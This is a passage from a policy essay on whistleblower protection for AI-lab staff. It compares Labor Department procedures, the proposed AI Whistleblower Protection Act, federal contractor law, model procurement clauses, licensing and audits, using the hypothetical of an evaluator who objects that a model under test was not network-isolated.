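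If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe the mechanic, it issues a preliminary order restoring his rank and lost pay. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the evidence from scratch. Under Section 211, an objection generally suspends the order, so the mechanic stays demoted in the meantime. Under the airline law, an order to reinstate a worker takes effect even if the company objects, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce these preliminary orders.

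The side that loses before the judge has about two weeks to petition the Administrative Review Board, the department's internal appeals body, and can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. The Board enforces its deadlines strictly. In July 2026 it dismissed a whistleblower's appeal against Moderna because the lawyer had filed it eight days late, even though the judge's order had omitted any notice of the right to appeal.

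The mechanic may take his claim to a federal district court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within a year and he has not caused the delay in bad faith.

### How long it takes

He may well need that way out. The U.S. Department of Labor summarizes the case of an American Airlines customer service agent who had reported, among other things, that staff were manipulating passenger counts on flights with weight restrictions. In December 2012 the airline ordered a medical examination and put her on unpaid leave until the results arrived. She complained in February 2013 to OSHA, which found no reasonable cause. Judges then dismissed her case twice without a hearing, and the Board revived it both times. She got a hearing in 2021, a decision in 2024 and a ruling from the Board on July 17, 2026.

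After more than thirteen years she had won back pay for roughly two months of leave, $2,000 in damages, and her litigation costs. The judge found that her safety reports had contributed to everything the airline did to her, but that the airline had proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have disciplined her, ordered the examination and eventually let her go anyway. It failed to prove this only for withholding her pay while it waited for the examination results. The case was unusually slow because the appeals board sent it back twice. The judge found a violation where OSHA's investigators had seen none, so a dismissal by OSHA need not end a complaint.

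OSHA's part of the process can also be slow. A truck driver who complained in November 2024 waited ten months for findings that were due by law within 60 days. The trucking law lets workers move to court after 210 days. He eventually did, but he had to start again with a new judge 17 months after his complaint. A frontier developer can train, test and release a model in less time than that. An evaluator who used this system might get her salary back, but only long after the test she objected to had ended.

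A smaller staff has made the delays harder to reduce. Conn Maciel Carey reports that OSHA's whistleblower program shrank from 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2025. The program took up 3,352 complaints in 2025, compared with an average of 3,027 a year from 2018 through 2023. That works out to about 29 complaints per employee, up from about 21. AI workers would probably add few cases, because few people work in the relevant jobs, but their complaints would face the same delays.

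OSHA has historically upheld only a small percentage of complaints outright, while many more have ended in settlements. These outcomes are poor evidence of how often employers retaliate. The low rate could result from weak complaints or overworked investigators, and a company may settle because it expects to lose or only because it wants to end the dispute.

The Trump administration's proposed budget for fiscal year 2027 would move 38 of the 114 employees to a new Office of Civil Rights within the Labor Department. That office would investigate complaints under every whistleblower law except OSHA's own. Those other laws produce about 30 percent of complaints, or around a thousand a year, so the employees who moved would have slightly fewer complaints per person than those who stayed. An AI law would presumably go to the new office. The office would also take over civil rights duties unrelated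 to safety, and Conn Maciel Carey notes that the department has published no guidance on how it would work.

For an AI worker, the complaint procedure matters more than which office handles the complaint. Under OSHA's own law, which protects people who complain about dangers employees face, a worker whose complaint the agency rejects can ask it to review the decision, but she cannot demand a hearing or sue on her own. Government lawyers decide whether to take her employer to court. Section 211 and the airline law let her pursue her case without them, and Grassley's bill follows the airline law.

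### The half of the system that AI lacks

Under Section 211, the Labor Department handles the mechanic's compensation, while the NRC can act against the company under 10 CFR 50.7. When the department tells the NRC about his complaint, the NRC learns that a test may have been falsified and that workers at the site may be demoted for reporting such problems. Congress told the NRC not to delay action on a serious hazard because a labor complaint is pending. If the department later decides that nobody retaliated, the NRC is not allowed to treat that decision as evidence that the equipment is safe.

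A labor law for AI would copy only the Labor Department's role, not the safety regulator's. The airline law also requires the Labor Department to inform the Federal Aviation Administration of each complaint. Grassley's bill borrows the airline procedure, but because AI has no equivalent agency, it directs the notice to the people named in the complaint, including the employer. The company would learn what the evaluator had alleged about its network, while no official with power over the test would necessarily hear of it. A short amendment could require the department to forward the safety allegation elsewhere, perhaps to the state attorney general or the Commerce Department's center for AI standards. The center could give technical advice but could not order a developer to stop a test.

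The Labor Department could not fill the gap. In the airline case, the Board repeated that it is not a "super-personnel department" that judges whether an employer's decisions were wise or fair. It asks whether a protected report contributed to a penalty. The evaluator in the dated-memo example would rightly lose, and the department would close the file. It has no general power to survey her colleagues, demand an answer to her original objection, or require an employee concerns program. If a worker wins, the order can go a little beyond money. Section 211 lets the department make a company take steps to "abate the violation", which might include posting a notice to staff, and Grassley's bill allows "any other appropriate remedy". But both powers apply only after a worker has proved a reprisal.

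### What the bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report either an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first term means only a security lapse that could let a person acquire advanced AI technology, by theft or otherwise. That covers an engineer who finds that outsiders could copy a model's weights. The evaluator is worried that the model itself could get out, so she would need the second term.

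Under the bill, an AI violation can be a breach of federal law in the course of developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second category is the bill's main advance on most existing law, since the danger does not have to break any rule or threaten fifty people. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the standard is well tested, because federal law has used it for decades to protect government employees and courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a worker need only act in good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, which is a slightly higher standard.

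Read literally, though, the bill covers the company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself, so it may not protect the first person to notice a problem. When the evaluator tells her manager about the network gap, nobody has yet failed to respond to anything. Her lawyer would argue that setting up the test without isolating the model was already an inadequate response, and a sympathetic judge would probably agree, but her employer could make her litigate the point. Adding the words "a substantial and specific danger, or" to the definition would remove the ambiguity.

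The same wording works well for a second warning. If the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring reasonably believed that the danger was specific and substantial, they could have reported the executives' reply as a failure to respond. The wording comes closer to the workplace duty than most bans on retaliation because it lets staff report that management never dealt with a concern, although nobody would have to act on the report.

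An evaluator can now also point to federal advice. On October 16, three federal bodies, including the Commerce Department's center, published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents while developers train and test AI agents. The practices include limiting agents' access to tools and networks, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ignoring the practices breaks no law, but citing them would help her show that her belief was reasonable.

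Her company's published promises would help her less than they would in California. In July 2026 the Review Board rejected a railroad worker's argument that federal law protected him for refusing to break his employer's safety policy. Federal rules required the railroad to have such policies, but the Board reasoned that breaking a policy was not the same as breaking the rule that required it. His case concerned a refusal to work, under a different law, but a developer could argue by analogy that departing from its own safety framework violates no federal law. California's SB 53 forecloses that argument by making the departure a violation.

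The bill lets a worker report to a broader range of people than SB 53 does. She may tell any member of Congress, so an OpenAI employee could have answered the House Democrats' questions about the three dismissals. She may also tell "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". Because the bill doesn't say "federal", that should cover a state attorney general and might cover the EU's AI Office. Inside the company, she may tell a supervisor or someone with authority to address the problem. The bill does not list journalists or outside researchers. It protects only "lawful" acts, and an employer who says a worker broke its data-access rules would surely argue that her act was unlawful.

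The bill protects contractors better than California law does, but it leaves a gap. A red-teamer whom the developer pays directly has the same rights as an employee. One who works for an outside testing firm has rights against that firm, because it pays her, but her internal reports are protected only if she makes them to people at the firm. If she warns a manager at the developer, and the developer tells her firm to take her off the contract, the bill gives her no obvious claim against the developer.

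A worker who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. If a developer fired an evaluator who earned $400,000 a year and she was out of work for 18 months, her doubled pay would come to $1.2 million. The bill doesn't mention equity, which can be worth far more than salary at these companies, so she would have to claim it as damages and persuade a judge or jury of its value.

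No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force a worker into private arbitration first. A non-disparagement agreement could still forbid her to criticize the company in a newspaper, because the bill gives her no right to do that.

A worker who files a complaint can move it to federal court, and have a jury trial, if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision in 180 days. Given the department's record, this would probably become the normal route for anyone who could afford it.

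| | Section 211 | Sarbanes-Oxley | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Nuclear workers | Staff of companies with registered securities, and of their contractors | Anyone paid to work by an employer in commerce |
| What they can report | Breaches of nuclear safety law | Fraud, breaches of securities rules | AI security lapses, breaches of federal law, failures to respond to specific dangers |
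| Time to complain | 180 days | 180 days | 90 days, taken from the airline law |
| Wait before going to court | 1 year | 180 days | 180 days |
| Back pay | Once | Once | Double |

The 90-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department is easy to overlook. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, or three years from when the worker learned the relevant facts, but she can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. The bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint, so the airline law's 90 days would seem to apply. A fired researcher who spent four months negotiating her severance might find that she had lost her claim. Congress could prevent this by giving AI workers the 180 days that nuclear workers have.

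### Where the bill stands

Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with Coons and two more senators from each party. It went to the Senate's health and labor committee, whose chairman, Bill Cassidy, later received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted nearly the same text to the defense bill, as Senate Amendment 6115. Because Congress passes a defense bill every year, it attracts proposals that might never get a vote alone. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the whistleblower bill's best chance of passing. They praise the amendment for adding contractors, though the original bill already covered independent contractors.

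In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 reports the attempt without naming an objector. Republican senators blocked the fast-track passage of two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues, but it isn't clear whether Grassley's was one of them. His bill was still pending on November 5.

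Congress was still negotiating the defense bill at the start of December, when Lau and colleagues described a push to add limits on chip exports. Congress could still add the amendment. If it doesn't, the bill expires with this Congress in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

A second option is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4. Sayidali and colleagues say it has its own whistleblower protections but call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. The draft has since been split into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December.

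That route is risky for staff because the draft would also displace state laws on how companies build models. Trahan's office said the draft would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would override SB 53, and after critics objected, it promised to revise the language. If Congress overrode SB 53's whistleblower section without replacing it, covered employees in California would lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

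A whistleblower coalition made a related objection in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). It supported Grassley's bill but said the bill would fulfil its potential only alongside "meaningful AI laws", which the country would not have if Congress stopped states from making them. The objection is stronger on what happens after a report, since an agency needs some law to enforce, than on who gets protection. The bill's first branch covers only violations of federal law, so a new state law would not directly widen it, and the second branch does not require an AI law.

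Sayidali and colleagues think the proposals get most things right, including protection for internal reports and the ban on forced arbitration. But they think Congress has not yet addressed all the pressures on AI insiders, and they want it to borrow more from other whistleblower laws. Their model is finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) eventually acted against the tactics companies used to buy silence. The SEC also pays rewards for some tips. Grassley's bill offers none, so an employee with valuable equity would still risk a great deal by reporting a danger and gain nothing if she was right.

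### What staff of listed developers already have

Some AI workers can already file complaints with the Labor Department. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with publicly registered securities, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It also protects employees of these companies' private contractors, so an outside evaluator working on Google's models might qualify.

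Anthropic may join them. Lau and colleagues report that on October 26 it publicly filed the registration document for a planned share offering. The act would cover its staff only once the registration takes effect. OpenAI was still privately held when it fired its three safety researchers, so they could not have relied on the act as OpenAI employees.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of fraud and of violations of SEC rules, so it doesn't cover the evaluator's objection to the test setup by itself. The law could protect her objection if her company had told investors that it isolated dangerous models during tests, because she would then be reporting a possible lie to shareholders. This would be similar to reporting a broken promise under SB 53.

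Going public could therefore widen protection, since a listed company has to tell investors a great deal about its risks. But it could also narrow protection, because a company that has warned of a risk can claim that it hid nothing. Anthropic's filing, for example, warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee would have a stronger complaint if the company described a risk as a possibility when she knew that it had already happened. Courts have let investors sue over such statements.

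Staff of private developers have one narrower protection from securities law. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including a private company, to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in 2024 that the company's confidentiality agreements did this, according to the National Whistleblower Center. But the SEC polices what companies tell investors, so an evaluator with a badly isolated model would still need somewhere else to report the problem.

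## The case for procurement conditions

A federal agency that buys an AI model can ask for things that no American regulator can yet require. The contract can require the developer to run an employee concerns program, pay an outside firm to survey its evaluators, and let government reviewers interview those evaluators privately. The agency can set these terms without having to show retaliation or wait for Congress to define "frontier developer."

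A contract term is the substitute closest in form to a license condition, because in both cases a company accepts a binding duty in return for something it wants. But a developer that rejects a contract term loses one customer and is still allowed to train models, whereas a reactor owner cannot run the reactor without accepting the license conditions.

Presidents have long used federal contracts to change how companies treat their staff, and can do so quickly. Executive Order 14398 of March 26, 2026 established that agencies should not do business with contractors whose diversity programs discriminate by race. A notice from GSA (the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency) describes the resulting clause. It applies to commercial purchases, and a contractor that breaks it risks suspension or debarment, which means exclusion from federal contracts. A speak-up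 clause could be imposed and enforced in the same way.

### What contractor law already protects

Staff of federal contractors already have a ban on retaliation, in two nearly identical laws. Section 4712 in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* covers contractors of most civilian agencies, and section 4701 in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* covers those of the Defense Department and NASA. Both protect an employee who reasonably believes that her information is evidence of one of five things:

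- gross mismanagement of a federal contract
- gross waste of federal funds
- abuse of authority relating to a contract
- a violation of law related to a contract
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"

The last category matters most for AI because, as in Senator Grassley's bill, the danger doesn't have to break any rule. Unlike the bill, contractor law plainly covers evidence of the danger itself, so the evaluator who first notices a gap in the test network would not have to wait for her managers to ignore it before reporting it.

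The employee may tell a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, the official who oversees the contract, law enforcement, or a court. Inside the company, she may tell anyone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. Her own manager might not qualify, because the manager runs tests and the company could argue that misconduct is somebody else's job. She would be safer copying in the compliance office. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers.

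The law is less clear on whether the danger must relate to the federal contract. The other four categories mention a contract or federal money, but this one does not, and the defense version puts it on a separate line. On a plain reading, an evaluator at a contractor could report a danger in an experimental model that no agency uses. However, the standard civilian clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.203-17 Contractor Employee Whistleblower Rights* (2023), refers to "employees working on this contract". A developer would cite those words against anyone who worked only on its commercial models. The statute should prevail, because it protects any employee of a contractor, but the evaluator might have to litigate the point. She would also have to work out which agency's inspector general to write to.

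She has three years to complain, compared with the 90 days that would seem to apply under Grassley's bill. Unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to allege a prohibited reprisal or repeats an earlier case, the inspector general investigates and reports within 180 days, or up to 180 days later with her consent. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. He can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and other damages, take other steps to undo the reprisal, and pay her legal costs. If he refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

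When a federal contractor appeals a reinstatement order, the order stays in force unless a court intervenes, whereas a nuclear company can usually suspend such an order by objecting to it. The Pentagon's revised regulation, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 3*, instead provides that an appeal "does stay" enforcement, apparently because a "not" was dropped. The statute controls, but a fired worker might have to argue the point.

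No employment agreement can waive these rights. A commenter on the rule behind the civilian clause asked whether whistleblower cases were exempt from arbitration agreements, and the reply in the Federal Register cited the ban on waivers. An employer could still argue that arbitration only changes where a case is heard and does not waive the rights themselves.

The largest exception is for intelligence work. Neither law applies to intelligence agencies, to disclosures about their activities, or to anything a worker discovered while providing services to such an agency. An engineer who finds a flaw while installing a model at the National Security Agency would need some other protection.

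### Models bought through a reseller or cloud platform

When agencies get AI models through a reseller or a cloud company, the developer may have no contract with the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 3.9*, in the version effective March 13, 2026, deals with most of this problem. It defines a subcontractor as any supplier, distributor or vendor that furnishes supplies or services "to or for" a prime contractor. The civilian clause goes into every contract of the agencies it covers, and contractors must include it in all subcontracts. The Pentagon's notice clause expressly covers commercial services and also passes to all subcontracts.

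A developer whose model reaches an agency through a cloud company probably counts as a subcontractor. This is uncertain because the regulation defines a subcontract as one for the performance of a government contract or another subcontract. The cloud company may have licensed the model for all its customers long before the agency signed up, so the developer could argue that it was supplying the cloud company rather than performing the government contract. A contract that required the developer's own signature would settle the matter.

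A second gap comes from the type of agreement. The Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, was an "other transaction", a type of agreement largely exempt from the acquisition regulation. Such agreements do not automatically include the standard clauses, so officials have to negotiate them in.

The regulation is also changing, because a 2025 order limits it to what statutes require or sound procurement needs. Buyers at GSA already follow a model text instead of the codified Part 3, which contains the whistleblower rules. The government proposed a permanent rewrite on June 23, 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*, reports that the rewrite keeps the whistleblower protections and removes obsolete language from a 2009 stimulus law. According to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*,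 the proposed rules include tables of the clauses that belong in commercial contracts and subcontracts. Dropping a clause from such a table would not repeal the statute, but fewer employees might hear about their rights.

### What a contractor risks

One existing rule works rather like a license application. To be eligible for a government contract, a company must represent that it will not make staff or subcontractors sign confidentiality agreements that restrict them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse on such contracts to federal investigators.

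However, a developer could truthfully make this promise even if its agreements barred warnings about dangerous models, as long as they allowed reports of contract fraud. The contracting officer may also take the company's word unless there is reason to doubt it. Because the ban comes from spending laws, Congress could use the next one to protect reports of safety dangers too.

If a company breaches any government contract, the agency can withhold payment or terminate the contract for cause. It can also suspend the company from new contracts during an investigation, or debar it across the government, usually for up to three years. Officials are supposed to use debarment to protect the government from an unreliable supplier rather than to punish.

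Neither contractor law lists any of these as a remedy for retaliation, and neither provides for a fine. A company that defies a reinstatement order may face exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, but a company that obeys owes only the worker's losses and costs. DoD names suspension and debarment as possible penalties for hiring certain former officials without an ethics opinion. It also tells its staff to report seven kinds of violation, including kickbacks and antitrust offenses but not retaliation, through the procedures that lead to exclusion. A contracting officer who receives a retaliation complaint forwards it to a lawyer or another appropriate party.

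Debarment for retaliation is probably rare, though an agency could use its general power to exclude companies that have proved irresponsible. Exclusion would be easiest to justify for a company that kept retaliating after being ordered to stop.

The threat of debarment may be more useful than debarment itself. A company facing exclusion can sometimes stay eligible by signing an administrative agreement to accept a compliance program or an outside monitor. Such an agreement resembles an NRC confirmatory order, and the company has a similar motive to sign it.

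### A model clause

Existing contract law bans retaliation but does not require a workplace where people speak. A clause that covered both duties might contain these terms:

| Term in plain words | What the buyer could verify |
|---|---|
| The developer signs, even if a reseller holds the contract. The clause covers everyone who builds, tests or secures the model, including outside testers. | Whether the developer's list of teams and firms matches the people who did the work |
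| Staff may take any honest safety or security concern to a manager, the concerns program, the agency or an inspector general. No agreement may stop them. | The wording of employment, severance and testing contracts |
| A concerns program outside the management chain logs each concern and answers it on its merits within 30 days. | Dates, answers and resulting changes, from a sample of the log |
| If someone alleges a reprisal, the developer keeps paying her until the inspector general reports. | Payroll records |
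| An outside firm surveys staff anonymously every six months and gives the results to the agency and the staff. | Whether people feel free to object, and whether that is changing |
| Government reviewers may interview staff without managers present. | Whether the log and the survey match what people say in private |
| After a breach, the developer owes a written plan within 30 days. If it misses the plan's deadlines, the agency withholds payment, then stops new orders, then refers the company for possible debarment. | Whether the developer did what its plan promised |

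Under this clause, the company would have to log and date the evaluator's objection to the test setup and answer her, but the test could still go ahead. A reviewer who saw that she had changed projects three days after objecting would ask why. The memo would clear the company, and the reviewer could then ask whether anyone had told her colleagues.

The interviews and the survey are the most important parts to keep, because a company can have a well-kept log that contains only trivial concerns. A buyer could also compare the number of concerns raised internally with the number taken to the government, as the NRC suggested in 1997. Even in an anonymous survey, people on a team of six may be identifiable, so the firm would have to combine results from small teams and lose some detail.

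Contracting officers would need technical help to review developers' answers, perhaps from the Commerce Department's center for AI standards. They know prices and delivery dates, but most could not judge an answer about network isolation. An agency might also need a statute or an executive order to support the clause, because federal rules for buying commercial products generally favor the terms that ordinary customers accept.

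### What the new AI buying rules cover

The government has been writing AI contract terms, but not about staff concerns. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. On March 6, 2026, GSA released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which defines "American AI Systems" as ones developed and produced in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) lists the clause's main subjects as the sources of AI, intellectual property, data use, change management and performance standards.

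The draft would have overridden the developers' own license terms, which shows how much a buyer can ask for. Industry objected, and GSA published a revision on June 17. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision protects trade secrets and gives a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the agency terminates for cause. The law firm PilieroMazza notes that the revision applies only where a language model will process government data, but that the duties of contractors it still covers are more detailed and enforceable. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described its obligations as substantial.

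This narrower scope would suit speak-up requirements poorly. A developer can isolate one agency's data from the rest of its business, but it can't sensibly have one safety culture for the evaluators of a government product and another for everyone else. Much of the risk also arises in testing, before any agency has data in the model.

California buys AI, and in March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The list doesn't include staff concerns. Adding them would create little extra work for the largest developers, since California's SB 53 already requires them to run an anonymous reporting channel. The state could also use the certifications to ask for figures on internal reports, which SB 53 lets companies keep to themselves.

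### How much leverage a buyer has

The federal government is probably a small customer for the largest developers. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. If the Pentagon spent $200 million with one developer in a single year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 that year, so withholding payment on those contracts would put little pressure on either company.

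Developers presumably offered those prices for other benefits, such as future sales or the credibility of having the government as a customer. Debarment would threaten these benefits as well as current revenue. It would hurt a smaller company that specializes in defense work far more than it would hurt Google.

The government also depends on its suppliers. An agency can buy from a rival if one developer rejects a speak-up clause, but if all the leading developers reject it, the agency has to drop the clause or do without their models. Debarment rules allow for this dependence by letting an agency head keep buying from an excluded company for a compelling reason, and officials who use a model every day will think they have such a reason. The clause would work best if every agency asked for the same terms at once, so that a developer could not avoid them by selling to a different agency.

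Contract terms set by executive order can disappear when the president changes. A 1965 executive order required federal contractors to take affirmative action in employment. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and issued the order against certain diversity programs fourteen months later. Companies that had built their personnel policies around the first order then had to check whether those policies violated the second. Terms set by statute are more durable. Section 4712 began as a four-year pilot program in 2013, and Congress made it permanent in 2016.

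### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a buyer to press Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its models, a demand unrelated to how the company treated its staff. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defense contractors. Anthropic went to court. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places GSA's March draft in the aftermath of this "very public breakup".

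The episode suggests that the government has more leverage than the small size of its contracts implies. Section 4713, which follows the civilian whistleblower law in the U.S. Code, lets agencies act against supply-chain risks in what they buy. Except in urgent national security cases, they must first notify the company and get a joint recommendation from their chief acquisition and information officers. But Anthropic accepted the loss of federal business rather than agree to the Pentagon's terms, so even heavy pressure may fail when a company objects on principle. A developer would have to concede much less to adopt an employee concerns program, and would find it awkward to refuse one in public.

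A harder problem arises when the buyer wants fewer restrictions on the product. An agency that enforces a speak-up clause is also waiting for the developer to deliver, whereas the NRC does not buy electricity from the reactors it inspects. If an evaluator objects that her company removed a safeguard at a military customer's request, and she can complain only to the contracting officer, her complaint goes to the same customer that requested the removal.

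Federal contractor law already gives some protection to an employee who raises concerns about a model the government has ordered. If an official asks the company to fire her for it, doing so is still illegal unless the request is a binding order that the official has authority to give. She can also take her concerns to an inspector general or a member of Congress, neither of whom is waiting for the model to be delivered. A speak-up clause that let her raise concerns only through the office that ordered the model would give her less protection than she has now.

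## The case for a license, and the case for outside audits instead

Unlike a federal customer, a licensing agency would not be waiting for the companies it oversees to deliver anything. It could also refuse to let a company train or release a model until managers had answered their staff's objections. An outside auditor has no such power. But finding out that a team has stopped speaking up mostly takes access, skill and the team's trust, and an auditor can have all of these without a licensing regime.

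### What a license would add

The best argument for a license is probably that it can give managers a reason to answer safety objections. Managers who brush off objections are often protecting a schedule, and a regulator that can withhold approval controls that schedule. Suppose OpenAI had needed approval to ship its models when two employees warned executives about poor monitoring. If the regulator had refused to consider applications while safety objections were unanswered, answering the two employees would have been the quickest way to ship.

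*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out in detail how such a regime might work. It proposes "approval regulation", under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of tests. The plan borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs:

1. Before training a model above a threshold of computing power, the company applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, the capabilities it expects, and its safety and security measures.
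2. During training, the company and the regulator agree on a list of requirements and a way to test each one.
3. After training, the company runs the tests. The regulator repeats a sample of them and inspects the sites.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues conditions for its use. Any other use is illegal.
5. Inspectors return after release, and the regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke the approval.

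A company could cheat by copying a model after a supervised training run and secretly letting its own engineers use it. *Certified Safe* considers this one of the hardest problems for its plan and relies partly on whistleblowers to expose it. It cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned the truth in August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. The plan therefore calls for federal whistleblower protections and rewards to be in place by the time approvals begin.

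A license would help staff in return, because an approval rule would give them many more violations to report. If the training authorization required the company to isolate the model during tests, the evaluator who noticed the gap in the network could report it as a violation without having to predict fifty casualties, as she might have to under SB 53.

The regulator would also have lasting leverage over the company, because rivals overtake the best models every year and the company would need approval for each new model it released to keep up. If the regulator caught a developer punishing an evaluator, the developer could expect a slower and more suspicious review of its next model. *Certified Safe* suggests that aircraft makers have less reason to comply because they need approval for new designs less often.

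These arguments mostly support the ban on retaliation. To enforce the workplace duty, the regulator would have to make it a condition of approval. For instance, before authorizing a training run, it could interview the evaluation team and check that managers had answered every open objection. It could refuse authorization without having to prove retaliation.

### Cost, delay and capture

*Certified Safe* identifies the need to write requirements for approval as perhaps the greatest threat to its own plan. The FAA's rules for transport airplanes contain thousands of specific conditions, based on decades of flights and crashes. Regulators have nothing comparable for AI and may miss dangers that nobody has yet seen. The paper also lists the harm to America's lead in AI as a serious unsolved problem. It expresses less concern about small companies, which would rarely train a model large enough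 to need approval.

Delay would affect developers more than any other drawback of a license. Since 1962 the Food and Drug Administration has had 180 days to reject a new drug, and a leading AI model could be overtaken in that time.

Delay could also make people less willing to speak. If an evaluator's objection can hold up a launch, it can cost all her colleagues money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and notes that a release or a rising share price could be such a reward. A license might therefore make managers listen to an objection but make teammates angrier with the person who raised it. The regulator could reduce this pressure by interviewing staff throughout the year, so that concerns came up long before a launch, and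 by requiring managers to answer objections but not to agree with them.

Regulators can also be captured, meaning they come to serve the companies they oversee. The FAA had full power to withhold approval from Boeing's 737 MAX. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a certification requirement, and Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. The FAA's power to refuse approval did little good when it made an exception and did not hear what people inside the company knew.

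### The closest bill in Congress

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company complies by submitting it and paying the fee, and one that doesn't owes $10,000 a day. The government would learn which companies owe a duty, which is one of the benefits of a license, but it would not decide whether they may operate.

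The bill's emergency power is stronger, but it puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas approval regulation requires a company to show that its model is safe. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have to find in writing that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and then justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day. But an evaluation team's fear does not amount to an imminent catastrophe, so the Secretary could not use this power to make managers respond to the team.

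### What an auditor would examine

The case for audits is that an auditor can already find out what staff are keeping to themselves, which a regulator would still have to do even if it could withhold a license. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management. People also tend to do their jobs better when they expect an audit.

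Most of the outside reviews that Homewood and colleagues discuss would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An audit of the workplace duty needs different evidence.

The auditor would survey staff anonymously, asking whether they would object to a test if doing so would delay a release, and compare the answers across teams and years. A high average can hide a team whose members don't speak up, so the results for evaluation and security staff matter more than the company's overall score. A low response rate is also a warning sign.

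The auditor has to choose whom to interview in confidence, because the company might otherwise send its most contented employees. The list should include contractors and people who have left the company. A useful question is which concern the person last decided not to raise, and why. Holding the interviews away from the office would make it harder for managers to work out who had talked.

The auditor would sample the company's log of concerns and check whether each answer dealt with the objection. She should also start from known faults and look for people who had foreseen them, because some concerns may never have been logged. After the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, an auditor could have looked for anyone at OpenAI who had foreseen it, found the two employees' emails, and checked whether the company had logged them as concerns.

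**Departures after objections.** Suppose 40 of a developer's 400 technical staff raised a formal concern last year, and ten of them (25%) have since left, compared with 36 of the other 360 (10%). The gap doesn't prove retaliation, since unhappy people may both complain more and leave more, but it gives the auditor a reason to read those ten objectors' exit interviews and severance agreements first. She would also compare transfers, bonuses and equity grants between the two groups, which would lead her to the evaluator's move to another project and then to the evaluator's unanswered objection.

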